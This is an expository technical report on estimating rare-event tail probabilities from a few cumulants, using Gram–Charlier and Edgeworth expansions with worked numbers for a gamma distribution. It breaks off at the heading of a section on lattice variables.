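# Estimating Tail and Rare-Event Probabilities from a Few Cumulants

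## Cumulants and small tail probabilities

The cumulants of a probability distribution, κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on, are numbers that describe its position and shape. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are compared with those of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A tail probability is the probability that a quantity exceeds some threshold. Statisticians often want to estimate P(X > x) for an x that X rarely reaches when they know only the first few cumulants of X, perhaps four, and not its full distribution. The Gram–Charlier and Edgeworth series do this by correcting a normal curve, the Cornish–Fisher expansion corrects the normal curve's quantiles, and the saddlepoint approximation uses the function that generates the cumulants.

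Several fields need estimates of small tail probabilities. Banks want to know what loss a portfolio will exceed on one day in a hundred or a thousand. Geneticists test so many variants at once that they take an association seriously only if chance alone would produce it with probability well below one in a million. Communications engineers design links on which perhaps one bit in a billion arrives wrong. In AI research, *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) addresses the probability that a predictor's output passes a threshold. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study the output tails of simple neural networks, partly because a very rare and very harmful event may never appear in the training samples.

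### A tail with an exact answer

Errors in a tail estimate are easiest to see when the exact probability is known. Let X be the sum of ten independent exponential waiting times, each with mean 1. Then X has a gamma distribution with shape 10 and scale 1. Its mean and variance are both 10, so its standard deviation is √10, about 3.16.

Think of events that arrive at random at an average rate of one per unit of time, with X as the arrival time of the tenth. Then X exceeds x exactly when fewer than ten events have arrived by time x, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance of that:

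P(X > x) = e^(−x) · (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x⁹/9!)

The formula gives 0.00500 for x = 20 and 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ for x = 30. These thresholds lie at z = 3.16 and z = 6.32, where z is the threshold's distance from the mean in standard deviations.

### What sampling costs

The obvious alternative to any formula is Monte Carlo sampling: draw X at random N times and report the fraction of draws in which the event occurs. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, work out how accurate this is. For an event of probability p the fraction is right on average and has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing its standard deviation by p gives the relative standard error,

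√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small.

Estimating p with a relative standard error of δ therefore requires about N = 1/(pδ²) draws. For δ = 0.1, this is 20,000 draws for the event X > 20 and 14 million for X > 30.

With far fewer than 1/p draws, the estimate is useless because none of its possible values is close to p. Suppose someone makes 10,000 draws to estimate P(X > 30). The chance that no draw exceeds 30 is about 93%, and the estimate is then zero. If one draw does exceed 30, the estimate is 1/10,000, which is 14 times the true value. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) counts an estimate of zero as a substantial error, even though it is off by only 7 millionths here, because an estimate of a tiny p is meaningful only if its error is small relative to p.

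A sample without hits still makes large values of p implausible. Beck and Zuev also give a Bayesian interpretation of the count, in which every value of p is equally plausible beforehand. If N draws produce zero hits, the posterior mean of p is then 1/(N + 2). For 10,000 draws, this is again about 14 times too high, and it reflects the sample size and hardly anything about X.

Always guessing zero gives a relative error of exactly 1, whatever p is. Sampling has a typical relative error of 1/√(Np), so it does worse than guessing zero when p is below 1/N. Wu and colleagues found this crossover in their network experiments.

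Sampling's accuracy depends only on p and N, so it needs no extra draws even when the system has thousands of random inputs and the event has a very irregular shape. No cumulant formula shares this strength. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, under which the event is common, and then reweights the draws to correct for the change. Beck and Zuev report that a good choice of that distribution greatly reduces the computation and a bad one gives very poor estimates. Choosing well requires knowing roughly where the rare event lies. In their main application, the failure of a bridge or building in an earthquake, each draw also requires a full structural simulation. A cumulant method doesn't need any draws to land in the tail. It infers the tail from numbers that mostly describe the bulk of the distribution, so its accuracy depends on how far the bulk determines the tail.

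### Moments and cumulants

The r-th moment of X is the expected value E[X^r]. All the moments fit into one function of an auxiliary variable t, the moment generating function M(t) = E[e^(tX)], because the coefficient of t^r in its power series is the r-th moment divided by r!. The cumulant generating function is the logarithm of M(t), and the cumulants are the numbers in its power series:

K(t) = log E[e^(tX)] = κ1·t + κ2·t²/2! + κ3·t³/3! + κ4·t⁴/4! + …

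Simon Fraser University's *Moment Generating Functions*, a set of course notes, expands the logarithm and collects the powers of t. With μ for the mean and σ² for the variance, the result is

- κ1 = μ
- κ2 = σ²
- κ3 = E[(X − μ)³]
- κ4 = E[(X − μ)⁴] − 3σ⁴

The second and third cumulants are the averages of the squared and cubed deviations from the mean, while cumulants from the fourth onward also include correction terms. To compare the shapes of distributions measured in different units, statisticians rescale them to variance 1. The third and fourth cumulants then become the skewness γ1 = κ3/κ2^(3/2) and the excess kurtosis γ2 = κ4/κ2².

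All this requires M(t) to be finite on some open interval around t = 0. Under that condition, every moment is finite and the power series holds near zero (Kolassa, 2006, *Series Approximation Methods in Statistics*). Heavy-tailed distributions can fail the condition. For the Cauchy distribution, whose density falls off only like 1/x², M(t) is infinite at every t except zero, as the Simon Fraser University notes point out. The same is true of every Student t distribution. A single exponential waiting time satisfies the condition, with M(t) = 1/(1 − t) for t below 1. Then K(t) = −log(1 − t) = t + t²/2 + t³/3 + …, and reading off the coefficients gives κ_r = (r − 1)!.

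### Why cumulants suit sums

We take the logarithm so that the r-th cumulant of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their r-th cumulants. If X and Y are independent, the expected value of e^(t(X+Y)) is the product of the expected values of e^(tX) and e^(tY), so the logarithms add, and so does each coefficient in their power series.

Central moments beyond the third do not add over independent sums. An exponential waiting time with mean 1 has fourth central moment E[(X − μ)⁴] = 9, but the sum of ten independent ones has 360, not 90. The fourth cumulant κ4 does add, from 6 for each term to 60 for the sum. Since the sum has variance 10, its fourth central moment is 60 + 3·10² = 360. Mattner (1999), in *What Are Cumulants?*, proved that among distributions with all moments finite, the continuous real-valued summaries that add over independent sums are exactly the finite linear combinations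 of cumulants.

By additivity, the gamma variable X has cumulant generating function K(t) = −10·log(1 − t) and cumulants κ_r = 10(r − 1)!. The first six cumulants are 10, 10, 20, 60, 240 and 1,200. The skewness is 20/10^(3/2) = 0.632 and the excess kurtosis is 60/10² = 0.6.

A normal distribution has K(t) = μt + σ²t²/2, so every cumulant above the second is zero. The third and higher cumulants of any other distribution therefore measure how it departs from a normal one, and Wu and colleagues use them this way for the activations inside a network.

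Sums of many terms come close to normal, and cumulants show how fast. Take n independent copies of a quantity with cumulants κ_r and standard deviation σ. Their sum has r-th cumulant nκ_r. Standardising the sum means dividing by its own standard deviation, σ√n, and a change of scale multiplies the r-th cumulant by the r-th power of the scale factor. (The crystallographers' union IUCr gives both rules in its reference tables.) The r-th cumulant of the standardised sum is therefore

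nκ_r/(σ√n)^r = (κ_r/σ^r) · n^(1 − r/2).

For a sum of n independent, identically distributed variables, the standardized third cumulant shrinks like 1/√n, the fourth like 1/n, and the fifth like n^(−3/2). One exponential waiting time has skewness 2 and excess kurtosis 6. The sum of ten such times has 0.632 and 0.6, and the sum of a hundred has 0.2 and 0.06. This decay is the central limit theorem expressed in cumulants. The powers of n also rank the corrections to a normal curve by size, so it can make sense to keep the first few and drop the rest.

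### Absolute and relative error

Using only the mean and variance amounts to treating X as normal. The table compares the result with the exact tail.

| Threshold | z | Exact probability | Normal approximation | Absolute error | Exact ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.16 | 0.00500 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0042 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 6.32 | 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ | about 56,000 |

The absolute error, the difference between the estimate and the true probability, is about 600 times smaller at 30 than at 20, but it is a poor measure of accuracy here because an estimate of zero would improve in the same way. The relative error, which divides that difference by the true probability, rises from 84% at 20 to 99.998% at 30. Even this understates the deterioration, because an estimate that is too low but still positive can never have a relative error above 100%. The ratio in the last column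 shows the deterioration better. Under the normal approximation, X would exceed 30 about once in eight billion trials, when it actually does so about once in 140,000.

The gap arises because the normal density falls off like e^(−z²/2), while the gamma density falls off roughly like e^(−x), which is far slower at large distances. This slower decay produces positive skewness and excess kurtosis, which the correction formulas use to approximate the tail.

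### Hermite polynomials

Those formulas multiply the normal density by polynomials of one particular family. Write φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) for the standard normal density. Differentiating φ k times gives φ again, multiplied by a polynomial of degree k and a sign:

(d/dz)^k φ(z) = (−1)^k · He_k(z) · φ(z)

The He_k are the Hermite polynomials, or Chebyshev–Hermite polynomials in the usage of Blinnikov and Moessner (1997), in *Expansions for nearly Gaussian distributions*, who give an explicit formula for every order. The first seven are

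- He_0 = 1
- He_1 = z
- He_2 = z² − 1
- He_3 = z³ − 3z
- He_4 = z⁴ − 6z² + 3
- He_5 = z⁵ − 10z³ + 15z
- He_6 = z⁶ − 15z⁴ + 45z² − 15

(Some books use a rescaled family, H_k, which goes with the weight e^(−z²) in place of e^(−z²/2). Mixing up the two is a common source of wrong coefficients.)

The polynomials He_k are useful here for two reasons. First, they are orthogonal under the normal density. If Z is standard normal, the expected value of He_j(Z)·He_k(Z) is zero when j ≠ k and k! when j = k, so He_3(Z) and He_4(Z) average to zero. For any other variable X, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, He_3(X) and He_4(X) average to γ1 and γ2, so each polynomial measures a different departure from normality. Second, the area under He_k·φ to the right of z is He_(k−1)(z)·φ(z), so a correction to the density gives a correction to the tail probability without numerical integration.

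The polynomials also grow quickly. He_6 is −65 at z = 3.16 and 41,785 at z = 6.32. A term with a small coefficient can therefore be a slight adjustment near the centre of the distribution but outweigh all the other terms farther out.

### Convergent and asymptotic series

Corrections of this sort form a series that has to be truncated, and more terms do not always improve the estimate. Even if the series converges, its early partial sums can be useless. The power series for e^(−x) converges for every x, but at x = 20 its terms grow to about 43 million in size before they shrink, and they nearly cancel to give a sum of about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

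An asymptotic expansion instead guarantees that, for a fixed number of terms, the error becomes negligible relative to the last term kept as some parameter grows, such as the number n of summands. Blinnikov and Moessner remark that the definition does not involve convergence.

The normal tail itself has such an expansion, which Kolassa derives by repeated integration by parts:

P(Z > z) = (φ(z)/z) · (1 − 1/z² + 3/z⁴ − 15/z⁶ + 105/z⁸ − …)

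The numerators are products of odd numbers, such as 1·3·5·7, and they eventually outgrow any power of z, so the series diverges for every z. Its early terms still give a good approximation. At z = 3.16 the sum in brackets should be 0.921, and five terms give 0.9255, an error of half a percent. The sixth term is the smallest. Later terms grow, and the fifteenth is 2.1, more than twice the correct sum. The expansion becomes more accurate as z increases, and the first term alone is within 2.4% at z = 6.32, compared with 8.6% at z = 3.16. Kolassa also shows that successive cut-offs fall alternately above and below the true value, so for this series the user can see how large the error might be.

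Expansions for sums give weaker guarantees in the tail. Their parameter is n, and Kolassa writes the typical guarantee as a bound on absolute error, the difference between the true and approximate probabilities. The bound is a power of 1/√n times a factor that depends on the threshold. For the normal approximation the power is 1/√n itself, about 0.3 when n is 10. An error of 7 millionths at x = 30 satisfies almost any bound of that size, even though the estimate is too small by a factor of 56,000.

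## The Gram–Charlier series

The Gram–Charlier series is the most direct way to turn cumulants into a tail estimate. It multiplies a normal density by a polynomial whose coefficients give the product the right skewness and kurtosis. Most of its faults come from the polynomial, which can go negative and grows too slowly to reproduce a heavier tail.

### Reading the coefficients off the moments

Rescale X to Z = (X − μ)/σ, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let f be the density of Z. Suppose that f equals the normal density times a sum of Hermite polynomials:

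f(z) = φ(z) · [c0 + c1·He_1(z) + c2·He_2(z) + c3·He_3(z) + …]

To find c_k, multiply both sides by He_k(z) and integrate over all z. On the right, orthogonality removes every term except the k-th, which leaves k!·c_k. On the left stands the expected value of He_k(Z). So

c_k = E[He_k(Z)]/k!

and since He_k is a polynomial, this is a combination of the first k moments. The rescaling gives c0 = 1 and c1 = c2 = 0. He_3(Z) and He_4(Z) average to γ1 and γ2, so c3 = γ1/6 and c4 = γ2/24. Stopping there gives the fourth-order density:

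f(z) ≈ φ(z) · [1 + (γ1/6)·He_3(z) + (γ2/24)·He_4(z)]

This function has total area 1, mean 0, variance 1, skewness γ1 and excess kurtosis γ2 exactly. From the sixth onward, the coefficients also include products of lower-order cumulants. For example, 720·c6 is the standardised sixth cumulant plus 10γ1². The Edgeworth expansion regroups these terms by powers of n.

Several people reached the Gram–Charlier series by different routes. *Model-independent analyses of non-Gaussianity in Planck CMB maps using Minkowski Functionals* (2017) credits Chebyshev with having it first and calls the usual name historically incorrect. The Danish actuary Jørgen Gram published on least-squares expansions of functions in 1883, and the Swedish astronomer Carl Charlier wrote on frequency curves in the early twentieth century. According to Hald's *The Early History of the Cumulants and the Gram-Charlier Series*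 (2000), the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele defined the cumulants, first by a recursion formula and later through the logarithm of the moment generating function. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Thiele, Thorvald Nicolai* remarks that "Thiele–Charlier" would have been just as good a name.

### The tail formula

The rule for the area under He_k·φ lets us integrate the density term by term. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

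P(Z > z) ≈ 1 − Φ(z) + φ(z) · [(γ1/6)·He_2(z) + (γ2/24)·He_3(z)]

*On approximations of Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall involving kurtosis* (2018) uses the equivalent formula for the distribution function and warns that the formula's "≈" has no rigorous justification.

For the gamma variable, with γ1 = 0.632 and γ2 = 0.6, the three parts of the estimate are:

| Threshold | Normal part | Skewness part | Kurtosis part | Total | Exact |
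|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00078 | 0.00255 | 0.00149 | 0.00482 | 0.00500 |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ |

At 20 the result is only 3.5% too low, whereas the plain normal estimate was too low by a factor of 6.4. But the two correction terms supply 84% of the total, which is reason to doubt that the terms after them can safely be dropped. At 30 the formula multiplies the normal estimate by about 65, but the correct factor is 56,000, so the result is too low by a factor of about 850. The ratio of the exact density to the normal density grows faster than any power of z here, so no fixed polynomial can approximate it throughout the tail.

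### Negative probabilities

Nothing in the derivation keeps the bracket positive. At z = −3, He_3 is −18 and He_4 is 30, so for the gamma example the bracket is

1 − 0.1054 × 18 + 0.025 × 30 = −0.147.

The approximate density is negative for z between about −4.43 and −2.81. In the original units, this is x from −4.0 to 1.1, although X cannot be negative. Integrating the density gives an estimate of −0.00047 for P(X < 1), whose true value is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷.

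Negative densities cause serious problems in some applications. Option traders use the series to describe the distribution that market prices imply for a future asset price. A butterfly spread is a bundle of options that pays off only if the asset's price ends in a given range. *Parametric properties of semi-nonparametric distributions, with applications to option valuation* (León, Mencia and Sentana, 2007) points out that the spread would have a negative price over a range where the density is negative. A trader could then collect money for taking on a position that never requires a payment.

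### Which pairs of skewness and kurtosis are safe

Barton and Dennis worked out numerically in 1952 where the density stays positive. Jondeau and Rockinger (1999), in *Estimating Gram-Charlier Expansions with Positivity Constraints*, build on their method, which treats the problem as one of geometry. For a fixed z, the equation "bracket = 0" is a straight line in the plane of pairs (γ1, γ2). As z varies the line sweeps across the plane, and the boundary of the safe region is the curve that all these lines touch. On that curve both the bracket and its derivative in z are zero. Solving the two equations gives

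γ1 = −24·He_3(z)/d(z), γ2 = 72·He_2(z)/d(z), with d(z) = z⁶ − 3z⁴ + 9z² + 9.

The values of z beyond ±√3 trace out the boundary. The largest skewness that it allows at several values of the excess kurtosis is:

| Excess kurtosis γ2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 2.449 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest \|γ1\| | 0 | 0.553 | 0.750 | 1.019 | 1.049 | 0.995 | 0 |

When the excess kurtosis γ2 is outside the range from 0 to 4, no skewness makes the density nonnegative everywhere, so the method cannot give a proper density with tails lighter than normal. The gamma example, with skewness 0.632 and γ2 = 0.6, lies just outside the region of nonnegative densities. A single exponential waiting time, with skewness 2 and γ2 = 6, lies far outside it. Even inside the region, the density can have more than one peak.

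A closed formula for the region took much longer. Kwon gave the first in 2019, with nested radicals and trigonometric functions, and Kim, Lee and Choi (2026), in *A Separation Method for Quartic Positivity and the Valid Region of Gram-Charlier densities*, replace it with inequalities that a pocket calculator can handle. Write a = γ1/6, b = γ2/24 and s = 3a² + 24b² + 4b. The density is positive everywhere when 0 < b < 1/6 and

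- 3a² + 48b² < √48·b·√s
- 6a²b + a² + 32b³ + 16b² < (2/√27)·s^(3/2)

(The last displayed formula in their paper misprints the constant 2/√27, but an earlier line gives it correctly.) The gamma example satisfies the upper inequality but violates the lower one, whose left side is 0.0233 and right side is 0.0220.

As the number of terms n grows, every skewed sum eventually leaves the region where the truncated series is nonnegative, even though the sum becomes nearly normal. Its skewness falls like n^(−1/2), but near the origin the largest skewness the boundary allows is proportional to γ2^(3/4), which falls faster, like n^(−3/4). The negative stretch moves outward and carries less and less probability, but it moves slowly. For a sum of a thousand exponential waiting times, it begins just short of five standard deviations below the mean, which may be where a lower-tail estimate is needed.

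### Two repairs

Constrained fitting keeps the fourth-order density but restricts its parameters to the region where the density is never negative. Jondeau and Rockinger do this with a change of variables. An optimiser searches over two unrestricted numbers, and a logistic function (an S-shaped curve with a floor and a ceiling) maps them so that γ2 lies between 0 and 4 and γ1 lies within the limits for that γ2. They try the method on options on the exchange rate between the French franc and the Deutsche Mark from 25 April 1997, a few days after President Chirac announced the dissolution of the National Assembly. The unrestricted fit falls outside the region and gives a density that is negative in places. The restricted fit gives a positive density, with markedly different skewness and kurtosis.

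If the true cumulants lie outside the region, a constrained density must have the wrong cumulants. For the gamma example, one could hold γ2 at 0.6 and lower γ1 to the permitted 0.553. This removes the negative density from the lower tail, but the estimate of P(X > 20) drops from 0.00482 to 0.00450, and its error grows from 3.5% to 10%.

Schlögl (2012), in *Option Pricing Where the Underlying Assets Follow a Gram/Charlier Density of Arbitrary Order*, extends constrained fitting to any even order. Odd orders always fail because an odd polynomial goes to minus infinity on one side, which would make the density negative. The set of permitted coefficients is convex, so the permitted steps along any search direction form a single interval, and his algorithm finds its ends by checking the roots of the polynomial. He fits five one-month euro–dollar option prices from 24 January 2008. Order 4 fits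 reasonably, order 6 fits better, and order 8 matches the prices to every digit he prints. That match means little, because order 8 has seven free parameters for five prices. The fitted skewness is −0.22 at order 4, −0.14 at order 6 and −0.10 at order 8, so the estimate depends heavily on where the series stops.

The other repair is to square the polynomial, which keeps the density from going negative whatever the coefficients. Gallant and Nychka introduced densities of the form φ(x)·[ν0 + ν1·H_1(x) + … + ν_m·H_m(x)]², divided by a constant that makes the total area 1, where the H_i are Hermite polynomials rescaled to unit norm. With m = 2, these densities have as many shape parameters as the fourth-order series, but León and colleagues show that they cover a much wider range of skewness and kurtosis, including kurtosis below the normal value.

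The squared version loses the plain series' direct link to cumulants, where γ1 and γ2 go straight into the formula. Even its mean and variance depend on all the ν_i, and every moment is a ratio of quadratic expressions in the ν_i, so someone who starts from four cumulants must first solve a set of nonlinear equations. This hardly matters for data analysts, who fit the ν_i to observations anyway. Neither repair changes how fast the far tail falls, because a positive polynomial times φ still decays essentially like e^(−z²/2).

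### When the full series converges

Perhaps more terms would help. Cramér gave conditions in 1925 under which the infinite series recovers the density, and Nishii (1993), in *Convergence of the Gram-Charier Expansion After the Normalizing Box-Cox Transformation*, restates them. The more widely applicable one requires f to have bounded variation on every finite interval (its total ups and downs there are finite) and requires the integral of

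f(x)·e^(x²/4)

over the whole line to be finite. The series then converges to f(x) wherever f is continuous. Roughly, the tails of f must be lighter than those of a normal distribution with variance 2.

A case that one can work by hand shows where the 2 comes from. Take a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², and expand it about the standard normal without rescaling it first. The Hermite polynomials satisfy Σ He_k(x)·t^k/k! = e^(tx − t²/2), and taking expected values of both sides gives

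Σ c_k·t^k = e^((σ² − 1)t²/2),

from which the coefficients follow. At x = 0 the series for f(0)/φ(0) becomes

1 + (1 − σ²)/2 + 3(1 − σ²)²/8 + 5(1 − σ²)³/16 + …

This is the binomial series for 1/σ, the correct answer, and it diverges as soon as σ² exceeds 2. For σ² = 1.5 the partial sums are 1, 0.75, 0.84, 0.80, and they close in on 0.816. For σ² = 3 they are 1, 0, 1.5, −1, 3.4, and they swing ever more widely around a true value of 0.577. Nothing is exotic about the target, which is itself a normal curve. (At exactly σ² = 2 Cramér's integral is infinite, yet the series at x = 0 still creeps to the right value, so his condition is sufficient without being strictly necessary.)

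Rescaling to variance 1 avoids this failure but doesn't solve the general problem. If the distribution is a mixture that includes a normal component with variance above 2, even one with very small weight, that component's coefficients eventually dominate and the series diverges, however little it adds to the first few cumulants.

The series converges on average, meaning that the integral of the squared error divided by φ shrinks to zero, exactly when the integral of f²/φ is finite. *Rényi Divergences in Central Limit Theorems* (2025) expresses this condition as a finite chi-square distance from the normal distribution. When it holds, the truncated series has the smallest such error among all polynomials of the same degree. Dividing by φ gives more weight to errors in the tail. Crystallographers use such expansions for the intensities of X-ray reflections, and IUCr's reference tables note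 that they fit the few strong reflections well by fitting the many weak and medium ones less well.

The gamma example fails both tests. Its standardised density falls off like e^(−√10·z) times a power of z, and the factor e^(z²/4) eventually overwhelms that. Here the series really does diverge. Its coefficients shrink roughly like 10^(−k/2), while the Hermite polynomials grow roughly like √(k!). Carrying the tail formula to higher orders, with the exact cumulants, gives:

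| Highest order kept | Estimate of P(X > 20) | Estimate of P(X > 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0048 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 6 | 0.0065 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 0.0045 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 0.0031 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 12 | 0.0102 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 14 | −0.0012 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Exact | 0.0050 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The good result at 20 from four cumulants was partly luck, since two more cumulants raise the error from 3.5% to 30%. At 30 the estimates pass the correct value near order 12 and keep rising, and no one would know to stop there without the exact answer.

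Nishii's own contribution is to get around the condition by raising the gamma variable to a power below one half, which gives it lighter tails. For the cube root, the series converges whenever the shape parameter exceeds 2/3. The cube root is so close to normal that the corrections are barely necessary. A plain normal curve for X^(1/3), with its approximate mean and variance, gives 0.00507 for P(X > 20) and 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ for P(X > 30), which are 1.4% and 19% too high. However, the method needs the mean and variance of X^(1/3), which the first four cumulants of X don't determine. Choosing the cube root also requires knowing that X is a gamma variable or something like it.

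### Tests in astrophysics

Astronomers find nearly normal distributions in the shapes of spectral lines and in the velocities of stars and galaxies. Blinnikov and Moessner compared three Hermite-type expansions for these applications. They tested them on the chi-square distribution, the sum of the squares of ν independent standard normal variables, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Chi-square distributions belong to the gamma family. Setting ν = 2 gives an exponential distribution, and ν = 20 gives the same distribution as this report's gamma example once both are standardised.

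For ν = 5, with skewness 1.26 and excess kurtosis 2.4, they plotted the Gram–Charlier density with 2, 6, 12 and 36 terms against the true one. The approximation quickly got worse as they added terms. They traced this to the e^(−x²/4) requirement, which an exponential tail cannot meet, and concluded that the series was the "most suspect" of the three.

The Gauss–Hermite expansion did much better on the same test with the same numbers of terms. It uses the polynomials H_k for the weight e^(−x²) and converges under far weaker conditions on the tail. But its coefficients are averages of H_k(X)·φ(X), which are not combinations of moments. An observer can compute them from a measured line profile but not from cumulants alone, so the expansion cannot be used for the problem of this report. Blinnikov and Moessner also object that it has no built-in measure of its accuracy.

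They preferred the Edgeworth expansion, though it diverges too. Its useful range was very small for ν = 2, but it did much better for ν = 5 and ν = 20. Its advantage is that the last term kept indicates the size of the error. They applied it to the velocities that cosmic strings, hypothetical line-like defects from the early universe, would give to surrounding matter. With one string per Hubble volume (roughly, the observable region at a given time) and terms up to tenth order, the estimated error was clearly smaller than the departure from normality they wanted to detect. At fourth order the margin was less clear. With ten strings, the error fell by about two orders of magnitude at fourth order and five at tenth. These comparisons are of density curves and do not measure the relative error of a tail probability.

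## The Edgeworth expansion

The Gram–Charlier series adds Hermite polynomials in order of degree. For a sum of n independent terms, this order is misleading because some high-degree corrections are as large as lower-degree ones. The Edgeworth expansion uses the same polynomials but groups them by powers of 1/√n. *Edgeworth expansions for lattice triangular arrays* dates Francis Ysidro Edgeworth's contribution to 1905. There is also a theorem about the size of the error under this grouping.

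### Deriving the series

The derivation uses the characteristic function ψ(t) = E[e^(i·t·X)], where i is the square root of −1. This is the moment generating function with t replaced by i·t. It is finite for every distribution and every real t, and expanding its logarithm in powers of i·t gives the same cumulants in the coefficients.

Let Z be the standardised sum of n independent copies of a variable, and write λ_r = κ_r/σ^r for the standardised cumulants of a single copy. The scaling rule gives Z the cumulants 0, 1, λ3/√n, λ4/n and so on, so

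log ψ_Z(t) = −t²/2 + λ3·(it)³/(6√n) + λ4·(it)⁴/(24n) + …

Now exponentiate. The factor e^(−t²/2) stays as it is, and the rest expands by e^u = 1 + u + u²/2 + … Collecting powers of 1/√n gives

ψ_Z(t) = e^(−t²/2) · [1 + λ3·(it)³/(6√n) + (1/n)·(λ4·(it)⁴/24 + λ3²·(it)⁶/72) + …]

The term in λ3² is half the square of the skewness term. The skewness term has order 1/√n, so the term in λ3² has order 1/n, the same as the kurtosis term.

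The remaining step is to turn ψ_Z back into a density. The inverse Fourier transform takes (it)^k·e^(−t²/2) to He_k(z)·φ(z). In terms of the sum's own skewness γ1 = λ3/√n and excess kurtosis γ2 = λ4/n, the density is

f(z) ≈ φ(z) · [1 + (γ1/6)·He_3(z) + (γ2/24)·He_4(z) + (γ1²/72)·He_6(z)]

The course notes *Edgeworth expansions* derive the same formula without taking the logarithm, by expanding the characteristic function of one term and raising the expansion to the n-th power.

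Up to order 1/n, the Edgeworth expansion adds only a He_6 term to the fourth-order Gram–Charlier density. Its coefficient, γ1²/72, is the skewness part of the sixth-order Gram–Charlier coefficient. The other part, the standardised sixth cumulant divided by 720, has order 1/n² and enters the expansion only at that order. The first four cumulants are therefore enough for all corrections up to order 1/n. For a sum of n exponential waiting times, γ1² = 4/n and γ2 = 6/n, so the He_4 and He_6 coefficients shrink at the same rate, and a larger n never justifies keeping the He_4 term while dropping the He_6 term.

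Integrating term by term gives the tail formula:

P(Z > z) ≈ 1 − Φ(z) + φ(z) · [(γ1/6)·He_2(z) + (γ2/24)·He_3(z) + (γ1²/72)·He_5(z)]

For the distribution function P(Z ≤ z), the bracket enters with a minus sign. (The notes omit the minus signs where they state the theorem, but the derivation below it ends with the correct formula.)

### The gamma example

For the sum of ten exponential waiting times, the expansion gives these estimates as more cumulants enter:

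| Cumulants used | P(X > 20) | Error | P(X > 30) | Exact ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 0.00078 | −84% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 56,000 |
| 3 | 0.0033 | −33% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,000 |
| 4 | 0.0055 | +11% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 160 |
| 5 | 0.0052 | +5% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 23 |
| 6 | 0.0047 | −5% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 |
| Exact | 0.0050 | | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | |

With four cumulants, the Edgeworth estimate at 20 is 11% too high, while the Gram–Charlier error is 3.5%. The better ordering makes the estimates steadier but doesn't guarantee a smaller error for a particular n and threshold. Adding two more cumulants reduces the Edgeworth error to 5% but raises the Gram–Charlier error to 30%.

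At 30, the four-cumulant estimate is about 160 times too low. The new He_5 term supplies 81% of that estimate, and each further cumulant multiplies the estimate by about 5 or more. Every correction exceeds the sum of all the terms before it, so even someone without the exact answer could see that the truncation cannot be trusted. At 20, by contrast, the fifth and sixth cumulants each change the estimate by less than 10%.

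Most of this is hard to see in a plot of absolute errors. *Playing with Edgeworth expansions*, from the same course notes, plots the errors between z = −4 and 4 for a sum of six exponential waiting times. The skewness correction greatly improves on the normal curve, and the corrections of order 1/n appear to add little. In the gamma table, those corrections change the estimate at 20 by two thirds, but a change of only 0.002 would hardly show on such a plot.

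The extra term does not remove the Gram–Charlier formula's negative probabilities in the lower tail. The four-cumulant formula gives 1.0005 for P(X > 1), and so −0.0005 for P(X < 1). Gerlovina and Hubbard (2021), in *General order adjusted Edgeworth expansions for generalized t-tests*, observe that such values usually occur in the thinner of the two tails, as here, and recommend checking each tail before choosing how many terms to keep. *Beyond Normality* (2025), which uses the expansion to correct p-values in online A/B tests, truncates the estimated distribution function to the range from 0 to 1. This gives a valid probability, but here it would only replace −0.0005 with 0.

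### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose the terms are independent and identically distributed with a finite fourth moment, and suppose their characteristic function satisfies Cramér's condition:

limsup |ψ(t)| < 1 as |t| → ∞

Then the error of the four-cumulant formula is o(1/n) uniformly over all thresholds z, meaning that n times the largest error over z goes to zero as n grows. Each further correction requires one more finite moment.

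Cramér's condition is a smoothness condition. In the complex plane, e^(itX) is an arrow of length 1 at angle tX, and ψ(t) is the average arrow. If X takes only whole-number values, all the arrows line up whenever t is a multiple of 2π, so |ψ(t)| returns to 1 at each of those points. For an exponential waiting time, |ψ(t)| = 1/√(1 + t²), which goes to zero as t grows. *Edgeworth Expansion by Stein's Method* (2022) gives a convenient sufficient condition, which is that part of the distribution, however small, has a density.

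The proof needs Cramér's condition because the power series describes ψ only near t = 0, while the inversion integral runs over all t. The characteristic function of the sum is a product of n equal factors. Away from zero, the condition keeps each factor below a constant less than 1 in absolute value, so the product shrinks exponentially in n and contributes almost nothing to the integral.

Cramér's condition fails for any variable with finitely many values. *A Uniform-in-P Edgeworth Expansion under Weak Cramér Conditions* (2018) notes that this includes the distributions from resampling a data set, and proves an expansion under a weaker condition that covers some discrete variables. When a statistic combines several averages and only one of the underlying variables is discrete, a partial version of Cramér's condition can be enough. Bai and Rao introduced this version in 1991, and *A general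 partial Cramér's condition for Edgeworth expansion* (2025) generalises it.

The theorem doesn't require the moment generating function to be finite. It applies to sums of Student t variables with five degrees of freedom, whose tails fall off only like a power of the threshold. Far enough out, the tail of such a sum is much heavier than φ times any polynomial, but the theorem still holds because both tails are much smaller than 1/n there.

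### Variables on a lattice

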